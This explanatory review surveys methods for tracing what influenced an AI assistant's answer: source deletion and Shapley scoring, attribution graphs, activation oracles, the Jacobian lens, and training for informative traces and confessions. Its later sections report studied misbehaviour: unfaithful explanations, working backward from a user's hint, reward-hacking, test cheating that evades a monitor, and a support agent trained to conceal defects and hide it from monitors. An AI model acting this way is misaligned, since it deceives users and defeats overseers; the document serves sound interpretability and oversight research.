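Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require the probability for every combination of pages. Eight pages have 256 combinations and 20 have over a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids testing every combination by scoring how well each source supports each key point of the answer, then calculating the Shapley values from those scores. This method is fast enough for live search and is meant to credit the providers of sources fairly. But because the scores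 measure support, it could credit a page that the model would have done just as well without.

Equal shares may not be fair to publishers either. If the parenting site copied its figures from the magazine, it would still get half the credit.

### How common duplicates are

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in long documents with charts and tables. For about a fifth of the questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place marked as its source. For financial reports, the share was about half.

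They then covered passages and asked four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, to answer again. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct when they covered only the marked passage, and 20% to 53% did when they covered every copy they had found. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, then, removing one passage would not have shown that the answer depended on the fact. They also ran ContextCite on one of the models. Passages with copies elsewhere scored about a third as high as passages without copies, because the credit was split among the copies.

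These percentages come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers chose questions for which a copy was always present. An AI model marked the copies, though two people checked a sample. Search results for one question probably overlap even more than the pages of one report, because many sites repeat the same press release or test result.

The obvious remedy is to remove all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues had a model find them, which closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering all the copies the researchers had marked. But the model found only about half of the pages that contained copies. Even finding every copy would not show which one the answer was based on. The parent could learn that the recommendation depended on the crash test, but not whether the assistant took it from the magazine or the parenting site.

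### Cheaper methods

The same MIT group later found a way to avoid most of the deletions. Language models compute *attention weights*, which control how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the next one. Hundreds of components, called attention heads, each produce their own weights, and averaging them all is an unreliable guide to which sources mattered. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used deletions on 2,000 example answers to learn which heads to rely on. Their method, AT2, then scores the sources for a new answer from attention weights alone.

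AT2 did about as well as the earlier approach did when it used many deletions. Preparing AT2 takes about 64,000 passes through the model, as many as ContextCite needs to score 2,000 answers. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single pass. This makes scoring practical for a company that answers millions of questions, though it would have to repeat the preparation for each new model. AT2 learns from ordinary random deletions, so it probably has the same difficulty with duplicates.

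Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods such as Shapley values were slow or less accurate on long inputs, so *TracLLM* uses a guided search to narrow down the influential passages.

### Pages that change the next search

All these methods treat the retrieved text as fixed. When an assistant searches several times, a page can also affect the answer by changing what the assistant looks for next.

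Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, studied this with a small open-weight model that could search Wikipedia up to four times per question. One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The first search returned a passage that named her as Linda Lingle but did not mention a party. The model put her name into its next search, which found the party. The model would not have known whom to look up without the first passage, even though that passage would seem useless to someone who read nothing else.

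The researchers removed each page the model had read, one at a time, and had the model redo everything that followed, including its later searches. They did this for 1,000 questions and 23,322 pages. They scored each page on whether removing it made the final answer worse, made the next search less successful or forced the model to search more. Separately, they tested whether the page alone helped a model answer the question. The correlation between the two measures was −0.026, practically zero. In 35.7% of cases, the page helped the search but didn't help on its own.

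That share includes every page with any overall benefit, however small, such as an answer that arrived one search sooner, so it does not mean that over a third of the pages changed the answer. The researchers also warn that their scores for pages read alone were unevenly distributed, which limits how much can be concluded from the headline figure. When they used a different measure of a page's apparent relevance, the share was 27.2%.

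An operator that deletes a page but keeps the later search results could miss the page's main effect. Suppose a forum thread mentions that Seat B is sold under another name, and the assistant searches for that name and finds a safety recall. If the operator deletes only the thread, the recall notice stays in the input and the thread looks irrelevant.

Repeating the searches takes far more computation. This study needed about 23 reruns per question for an assistant limited to four searches. A research report based on 200 searches, with ten pages from each, could need 2,000 reruns, many of them involving further searches. Results on the live web may also have changed since the first run, so the operator would need a saved copy of the search index.

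### Pages that survive in the reasoning

A reasoning trace can hide a page's influence in a similar way. If the trace quotes the magazine's crash-test score, deleting the magazine's page leaves the score in the input, so the answer would appear to depend on the trace and not on the page. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes the same failure in long conversations, where a method may identify the assistant's earlier summary but miss the original source.

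Researchers have begun to measure the links between the steps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to score both the sources and the written reasoning of a small version of DeepSeek-R1. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT, which splits written reasoning into steps and estimates how the probability of each step depends on the earlier ones. On four reasoning models, AttriCoT's scores predicted the models' behaviour better than other methods' scores did. The first and last steps appeared to have a special influence. But AttriCoT normally removes one step at a time, so repeated steps could cause the same problem as duplicate pages.

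The tester can instead delete the page and have the model reason again from the beginning. This captures the page's whole effect, but the new trace will also differ from the old one for other reasons, so the tester must again count answers over many runs.

### Who can run these tests

A company that runs its own model has everything it needs, including the probabilities and the attention weights. A shop that builds its assistant on another company's model can still remove products from its own catalogue and measure how the recommendations change, but it can use ContextCite only if the model's owner lets it obtain the probability of a given answer.

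A developer can run ContextCite on their own documents with an open-weight model, since the code is public. A hospital, for example, could check which guideline an answer depended on. But a hosted search tool may only let developers block whole websites.

The parent using ChatGPT or Google's AI Mode can't delete anything from the input. Telling the assistant to ignore the magazine adds an instruction but may leave the magazine's text in the input. The parent could paste the pages into a new conversation and leave one out, but the original answer may have come from snippets, or from pages the parent never saw.

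### What an operator would have to publish

The operator should tell the parent that the assistant recommends Seat A with probability 0.9 when it has all the pages, and 0.2 without the two that report the crash test. A number beside each link would not make this clear. In the example with two pages, 0.35 beside each would suggest a modest influence, and a test that removed one page at a time would show zeros. The operator should also give the probability with no pages, which shows how far the model would favour Seat A from its training and instructions.

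The scores also need to cover everything in the input, including pages the answer does not cite and the operator's own instructions. Software can delete an instruction such as "favour seats in stock" as easily as a sentence from a review. An operator that scored only the cited pages could present them as the most influential sources even if the instruction had more influence.

For anyone to check the scores, the operator would have to state whether it removed sentences or whole pages, how it grouped duplicates, and whether it repeated the later searches and the reasoning after each deletion. It should also report which version of the model it tested and how well the scores predicted the effects of deletions that weren't used to calculate them. An auditor could then repeat a random sample of the deletions on the operator's premises. These checks matter most if the scores determine payments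 to publishers, because the operator could reduce what it owes by choosing a method that gives widely repeated facts almost no credit.

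## Reading a model's internal computation

Removing a page from the input shows whether the answer depended on that page, but not how the model used it to reach the answer. Anyone who has the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 whenever a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

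The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This explanation is plausible because it describes the method most people learned at school and leads to the right result, but it is not faithful to Claude's computation. Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no carrying step, and the 9 in 95 came from the rough estimate.

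Claude's explanation of how it did a sum can differ from the method it used, because nothing in its training forces the two to agree. It learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, and it learned to do sums through adjustments to its weights that no one designed. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

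### How to build an attribution graph

The method behind this finding appears in a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. It begins with a replacement. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons tells a reader little. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to one idea. Training minimises

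reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

The first term keeps the copy accurate. The second keeps the number of active features small enough to study, and the researchers choose its strength, λ. For Haiku, they trained 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. To label a feature, a person reads the passages that activate it most strongly. If the passages are all about Texas, the label is "Texas".

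In a small test model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which no one can interpret, to restore whatever the features failed to reproduce.

The next step is to trace which features feed which. Software computes

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

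If the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" has an activation of 2, and its connection to the "sum ends in 5" feature has a strength of 1.5, it contributes 3 to the second feature. An *attribution graph* shows features as points and these contributions as arrows.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the software keeps only the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the points and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of points often remain, and researchers group similar ones by hand.

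The pruned graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model and observed its output. When they suppressed "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, although treating both numbers as ending in 6 would have given 92.

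These wrong answers don't rule out carrying, because 9 plus 9 also carries a one. Suppressing parts of the model's internal computation gives better evidence. Suppressing the last digits left the "near 92" features mostly intact, and suppressing the rough sizes did not affect the last-digit path. In the schoolbook method the tens depend on the carry, so the two paths could not be this independent.

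The researchers can also replace one feature with another. Claude normally completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed its "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento".

### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also used the method on a small version of the planted-hint test. They asked Claude to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. They also told Claude that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

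Claude's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to the user's suggested answer of 4. According to the graph, Claude had got 0.8 by dividing that 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps consistently led to the new one.

An outsider could run that last test too. The graph also shows how the hint took effect, and that the model worked backward from the result to write a line it presented as a calculation.

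In a version without the hint, Claude claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the task was to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that Claude did compute the square root of 64, and a wrong suggestion from the user did not change its final answer. The real steps and the invented ones look much the same to someone who reads only the text.

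The researchers had a clear idea of what they would find before they built these graphs. They also could not explain why Claude took up the user's hint.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture a small part of what the model did. They warn that an audit by this method would very likely miss an important computation, so finding nothing wrong is only slight evidence that a model is safe.

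The graphs take the model's attention weights as given, so they don't explain why it drew on one part of its input rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed, in effect, that Claude answered "B" because of a feature that was active on option B, but it didn't show how Claude picked out 1945. This gap is a particular problem for recommendations. If a model chose between two car seats described in the same input, the graph could easily leave out how it chose.

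In another case, Anthropic had trained a model to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features that represent those biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features contributed most, apparently because training had linked them directly to chocolate.

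A shopping assistant could learn to favour a brand of car seat in the same way. An auditor who searched its activations for anything about advertisers or commissions might find little, because the preference would be part of how the model represents car seats.

### Activation oracles

Building a graph takes specialists, so other researchers have tried to get explanations in ordinary sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original on some text, record its activations and insert them into the copy at placeholder positions in a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The insertion follows the formula

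h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the recorded activation, h is the activation the copy would have computed at that position, and ‖ ‖ means vector length. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h, so that the inserted activation is neither too weak nor too strong.

The copy then trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions the original model had received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the copy must give the words that came just before or after the recorded activations. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion.

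To check the answers, the team used models that they or other researchers had trained to have secrets. None of these secrets could be read directly from the text the model received.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never writes | 21% | 4% (best earlier method that reads activations) |
| A hidden instruction that the model follows but never reveals | 59% | 52% (best earlier method that reads activations) |
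| Facts about invented people, open-weight models | about 14% | about 5% (untrained copy) |
| The same kind of facts, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35% | – |

The oracles beat older methods, but they were wrong about the secret word four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues say that an oracle often guesses when it has little information, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. It also gives an answer without showing the mechanism behind it.

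*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports worse results outside such tests. The oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and when the testers pressed for detail, the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. Many apparent successes came from *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the same work, adds that they showed some signal on tasks similar to those they were trained on.

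Text inversion would be particularly misleading for the parent. If an oracle were asked why the assistant prefers Seat A, it might infer from the activations that the surrounding text discusses crash tests and answer "because of its crash tests". This would repeat the assistant's own plausible reason, but with more authority because it came from inside the model.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) later tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They trained their oracles partly on questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning trace, choosing questions for which the text so far was a poor guide to the answer. On the team's own tests, adjusted so that guessing scores 0, the full set of improvements raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435, but the oracles "still hallucinate frequently".

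Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to discard many wrong answers. They ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. In the secret-word game, accuracy was 46.6% without this filter. With it, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them right, and discard about 280 other correct answers. The filter can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time, and text inversion could well be such an error.

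### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that puts activations into words without training a second language model to interpret them (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The lens measures which words an activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later on.

The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would alter those at the final layer, for the current token and every later one. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. The average matters because it separates a general readiness to mention something from whatever one particular prompt requires. To read an activation h, they compute

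word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible tokens. The norm step rescales the activations, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the sentence. In one model that researchers had trained to misbehave, the lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias", and in another it showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". It also showed Claude recognising that web search results contained planted instructions, which is close to what an auditor of a search assistant would want to see.

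To test whether the words shown by the lens affect Claude's answers, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category and then name it. When the lens showed "Soccer", they swapped the direction for that word with the one for "Rugby", and Claude said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then split Claude's fuller representation of each item into a part the lens can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

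Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, while the rest runs unnoticed. The unnoticed part is the problem for anyone who wants a faithful explanation. The part that the lens can express accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. The standard version of the lens covers only ideas that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

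The lens can also miss something the model is clearly using. When Claude had to continue a story set in the past, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" didn't appear in the readings unless Claude was asked when the events took place. In the same way, an assistant might favour Seat A because it came first on the page, and the lens might not show "first".

### When the explanation is itself wrong

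A language model writes the oracle's answer, so the answer may be plausible and wrong for the same reasons as the explanation it was meant to check. The other two methods are less prone to this problem, but people still have to interpret the labels and lists of words. Ameisen and colleagues made many labelling mistakes even in arithmetic, where they could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For example, they first labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it stood for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

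The usual reply is that interventions can test an explanation regardless of who or what produced it. If an oracle's explanation is that the assistant chose Seat A because the shop had it in stock, researchers can suppress the activations that represent stock and count how often the assistant still chooses Seat A. If the rate doesn't change, that is evidence against the explanation, even if it sounds sensible.

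This is a strong reply when the test is possible, but an oracle supplies only a sentence, so someone still has to find the activations that represent stock. If they choose the wrong ones, a true explanation could look false. Suppressing the right ones may also disturb other things they represent.

A failed test can also mislead because blocking one path may not change the answer if another path produces it too. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths behind almost every answer, including a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas". Similarly, deleting one of two pages that report the same crash test may change nothing.

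Researchers often have to change a model's internal activity well beyond its normal range to see an effect. Claude normally declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it doesn't recognise the name. When researchers activated its features for familiar people and known answers, it named a seemingly random sport. But the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers suspected they had found only part of the mechanism.

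Some of the tests can't fail, because Lindsey and colleagues hold certain layers at fixed values during a test, which makes some effects within those layers match the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Even a successful intervention establishes only that a factor mattered, not that the explanation is complete.

A counterfactual test is easier than internal methods for checking the influence of anything in the input, such as the shop's stock figures, and internal methods are most useful there for suggesting what to delete. They have a larger advantage for checking influences from training, because suppressing a feature takes far less work than training another model without the suspect data.

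### Why none of this reaches the parent

All three methods need the model's weights, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the lens on one such model. But a reading from an open model is little help in explaining why ChatGPT recommended a particular car seat.

The work required is a serious obstacle to using the graphs and a smaller one for the other methods. When a graph works, a trained researcher needs one to two hours to understand it, and more time to test it. A company could do this for a disputed medical answer, but not for millions of shopping questions. An oracle or a lens takes effort to prepare for each new model, but little to use after that, even if the operator asks every question ten times.

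These graphs are harder to use when the input or the model's reasoning is long. Each graph explains one token. At 235 active features per token, a 10,000-token input, which a few web pages can easily fill, would have over two million active features before pruning. If the model also writes a long reasoning trace, the graph for the final recommendation may lead back only to a sentence in the trace, such as "Seat A is safer". The researcher then needs another graph to explain that sentence, and perhaps many more for the sentences before it.

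Reading the trace is often easier than using an oracle, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings it gives the same insight. They expect oracles to be most valuable when a model does a lot of work without writing it down, as GPT-6 Astra increasingly does.

Finally, much of a search assistant lies outside the language model. The model's activations may show why it wrote a particular search query and how it handled the pages that came back, but they can't show why the search engine ranked the magazine's test below a manufacturer's advertisement, or why a filter removed the test. If the shop's software removes out-of-stock seats before the model receives the list, the model may choose the best remaining seat for exactly the reasons it gives, and its activations won't show that a safer seat was removed.

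## Training models to report what influenced them

The methods described so far examine an existing model's inputs, written reasoning or activations for evidence of how it reached an answer. A developer could also train the model to give a more reliable account of this itself.

The obvious training method, rewarding reasoning traces that a monitor approves of, can teach a model to hide what influenced it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model wrote short programs and earned rewards for passing the tests it could see and for traces that the monitor did not flag. The researchers chose the run with the most cheating for their experiment. In that run, 86.3% of the programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught 1.4% of these cheats.

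The researchers then tried a reward that does not depend on what any reader thinks of the trace.

### A reward for informative traces

The reward measures how much a trace reveals about the answer that follows it. Suppose an assistant recommends Seat A with probability 0.2 given the parent's question alone, and with probability 0.8 given the question and a particular trace. The trace adds

log₂(0.8 / 0.2) = 2 bits

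Each doubling of the answer's probability adds one bit. If the probability were 0.8 whatever the trace contained, the trace would add log₂(0.8 / 0.8) = 0 bits.

The probability given the question alone is an average over all the traces the model might write, so the software samples several traces for each question and calculates

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) × [ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) × Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

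Here x is the question, zᵢ is one of the n sampled traces, and oᵢ is the answer that followed it. The term π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) is the probability the model gives that answer after its own trace, and the sum adds the answer's probabilities after each of the n traces. Dividing by |oᵢ|, the answer's length in tokens, keeps long answers from scoring higher. Because the average includes the answer's own trace, the estimate with eight samples can't exceed 3 bits (log₂ 8) before this division, however informative the trace is.

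The training then solves

maximise R(θ) subject to D(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, and R is the average reward over the least informative 75% of traces, so the model gains nothing by improving traces that are already good. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is the same model before this training began. D measures how far the probabilities of the answers that follow a given trace have moved, and ε is the limit on that movement. With only two possible answers, D is

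(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

where q is the old probability of one answer after a certain trace and p is the new one. If a trace used to lead to Seat A 80% of the time and now does so 55% of the time, D is 0.25² / 0.16, or 0.39. The limit in two of the experiments was 0.4.

Without a limit, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code in which a trace about crash tests means "recommend the shop's brand". The limit discourages this by requiring existing traces to keep roughly the same effects as before. The training also uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model gets no feedback on how to fool a particular monitor.

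This method optimises traces directly, which OpenAI has committed not to do, but the reward never depends on whether a trace looks innocent.

### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models that they had first made harder to monitor.

They trained the first, gpt-oss-120b, to write shorter traces, which cut the median on a set of difficult science questions from 881 tokens to 261. Another language model scored the traces from 0 to 4, based on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning behind the answer. The shorter traces scored 3.48 on average, down from 3.79. The new training raised the score to 3.66 and the median to 384 tokens, recovering 56% of the loss in score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The paper's abstract claims that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, but for the same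 model it recovered only 42% on a broad set of academic questions and 24% on competition mathematics.

The second, the cheating programmer, cheated in 26.6% of its programs after the new training and solved 48.6% of the problems properly, up from 11.2%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other programs. Because there were far fewer cheats, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. When the researchers removed the limit on D, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheats but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other programs.

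A trace can become more informative because the model admits to cheating or because it stops cheating. To find out how much of the improvement came from the traces, the researchers gave the retrained model's traces to the old, cheating model and had it write the code. The old model solved 47.6% of the problems with the new traces and 12.0% with its own. The new traces therefore produced most of the improvement, and they had kept their ordinary meaning, since the old model could use them just as well. Much of the gain came from the model behaving better, which is welcome but different from reporting the same behaviour more candidly.

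The third model, a version of gpt-oss-120b, is the closest to a shopping assistant. It played a support agent for an invented company, NovaTech. It received internal reports confirming a product defect, and a customer asked whether the company knew of one. Following a method by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, the researchers had trained it on invented documents that taught it to conceal defects, and then on others that described a monitor looking for such concealment. Its reasoning traces became less revealing, even though none of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. In one trace, it noted the internal report and the lack of a public advisory, then concluded that the correct "public-facing answer" was no.

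When there was a defect, this model denied it in 55.6% of conversations, and a monitor recognised 39.5% of the denials from the trace. After the new training, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of these conversations, and the monitor recognised 93.1% of the denials. The denial rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Without the limit on D, the denials disappeared, so the limit can also reduce an improvement.

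### Results on ordinary models

The results on ordinary models are more relevant to search assistants, because nobody has deliberately damaged most commercial models in these ways. The researchers trained a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests. Two monitors read each request and part of the trace, then predicted whether the rest of the response would be safe. Their accuracy rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, with the largest gain from 63.8% to 74.6%. Guessing would score 50%.

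The undamaged gpt-oss-120b had less room to improve. Its score on the science questions rose from 3.79 to 3.84, while its median trace became 44% longer. The longer traces are the main drawback, because the model lost little or no ability. Its accuracy went from 50.4% to 49.6% on the science questions, from 78.6% to 79.0% on the academic questions, and from 77.9% to 80.8% on competition mathematics.

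The researchers also checked whether the training increased trace control in the model with shortened traces, and found no meaningful change after adjusting for length. They did not test the method on stronger models that act on their own, or check whether later training would undo the gains.

### What an informative trace can omit

A reasoning trace can predict an answer without giving the reason for it. If the assistant writes "I'll recommend Seat A", the probability of that answer might rise from 0.2 to 0.99, a gain of 2.3 bits. A careful comparison of crash tests that raises the probability to 0.8 would add only 2 bits.

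An earlier paper on the same kind of reward, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that it could in principle push a trace to copy the answer. The researchers did not see this happen, and suggest that copying is unlikely because the model has not fully settled on its answer when it writes the trace. They also point out that an after-the-fact explanation can carry information about the answer. Their mathematics shows why more information may not help a monitor:

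I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

X is the prompt, Z is the trace and O is the answer. Y is a property that a monitor is meant to detect, such as whether the answer recommends the shop's own brand. The left side is the average amount of information that the trace adds about the answer, and training increases this amount. The first term on the right is the information about Y, and the second is everything else the trace reveals about the answer, such as its wording. Training can increase the left side by increasing only the second term.

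Even this formula doesn't cover the parent's question of whether the shop's stock changed the recommendation. Y has to be something an observer could judge from the prompt and the answer, but that question depends on what the assistant would have recommended otherwise. The training could also have nothing to reward when an influence is strong. If an instruction from the shop made the assistant choose Seat A whatever its trace said, the trace could not add information about the choice.

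Anwar and colleagues came close to testing this when they had gpt-oss-20b judge ethical dilemmas with a cue that favoured answer B. After training, 32% of the model's traces contained at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, compared with 24% before. The increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 16 percentage points, and the traces had more than doubled in length. The model still chose B about as often (30% of the time, compared with 29% before). The researchers measured whether passages in the trace affected the answer, but not whether the trace mentioned the cue. They say they study whether a trace contains a usable signal of what the model will do, rather than a complete account of its computation.

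### Confessions

OpenAI trains models to write a separate report after the answer, disclosing when they broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) presents an early version of this method. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the model lists what a good answer should have done, states whether its answer did each of these things, and adds any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model rewards the report only for honesty. The report does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it gained and can earn more by admitting it.

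The model that judges the report can make mistakes, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty can still be the easiest way to earn the reward. An honest report earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest reports more often than false ones. This is likely when the model can point to exactly what it did wrong, because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

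They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and such tricks often fooled the judge. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting broken rules in the answers. The confessions became nearly 100% accurate, even though the same judge scored them.

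Training also helped on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. Models that had misbehaved became more likely to admit failing an objective and less likely to say they were unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because of borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not give its motive.

The results are less encouraging for a shopping recommendation. In OpenAI's tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse in many cases with the confession than with the trace, though in some the confession helped. Barak and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the training concerns wrongdoing rather than influence. They also found that models were less likely to confess to breaking a rule when they broke it out of confusion than when they broke it deliberately.

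A model that favours whichever seat comes first has broken no explicit instruction and may have nothing obvious to report. The argument about the judge is also weaker here. If nothing in the conversation suggests that the order mattered, the judge will almost always accept a report that omits it, so an honest admission can hardly be accepted more often.

One clear advantage of confessions over traces is that confessions work even when a model writes no reasoning. This will matter more if other models come to write down less of their reasoning, as Astra does.

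Training a model to report what influenced its answers changes the same weights that produce those answers, so it could change the answers too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on to write the report. Software switches the add-on off while the model writes its answer, so the training does not affect the answer, but the report could still be wrong.

A model's honest report can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make models stop lying and found that general training against deception and prompts that encourage honesty worked best. The paper defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Claude's claim that it had "carried the 1" may not have been a lie in this sense, so making Claude more honest would not necessarily have corrected it.

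### Explanations trained on measured effects

A third approach rewards a model only when its explanation matches the result of an experiment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the answers of Qwen3-8B with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The training minimises

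loss = −average of ln p(E | q)

Here q is a question about the model, E is the correct explanation according to the experiment, and p is the probability the copy assigns to E. The copy therefore gets no credit for a plausible explanation that contradicts the experiment. The researchers also trained copies this way to predict the effect of changing the model's activations and to describe what its internal features represent.

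The table shows how often each model's prediction was completely right.

| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Changing an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Before training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in about half. The trained copy also did better than Llama, which was trained on the same kind of examples. This suggests that the copy draws on something it shares with the original model, not just on how models usually respond to hints.

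This method comes closest to training for faithfulness, because a counterfactual test supplies the correct answers. But the test questions resembled the training questions, the hints were blunt, and the answers were single letters with no reasoning before them. Someone also has to name the factor to ask about. To measure the effect of one hint, it would be simpler to remove it and rerun the model. Training would be more useful for an assistant that has read 50 pages, because the trained copy could estimate each page's effect without 50 reruns.

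The copy would also learn the experiment's flaws, so if two pages described the same crash test, it might report that neither mattered. Li and colleagues warn that such explanations always need checking against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high, and that more accurate explanations could lead people to trust a model too much.

### Reports of influences that were not there

Demanding more disclosure can also produce false reports. Mehta's instruction to report hints had this effect, and a reward for disclosure alone could too.

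Suppose half of all questions contain a hint. If a model reports every real hint and also reports one in 68.2% of the other questions, as in Mehta's tests, the probability that a question with a reported hint really has one is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.682) = 59%

The report raises the probability only from 50% to 59%. The absence of a report would be much better evidence, but such models rarely omit one. A parent who saw "the shop's stock may have influenced this answer" under most recommendations would soon ignore it.

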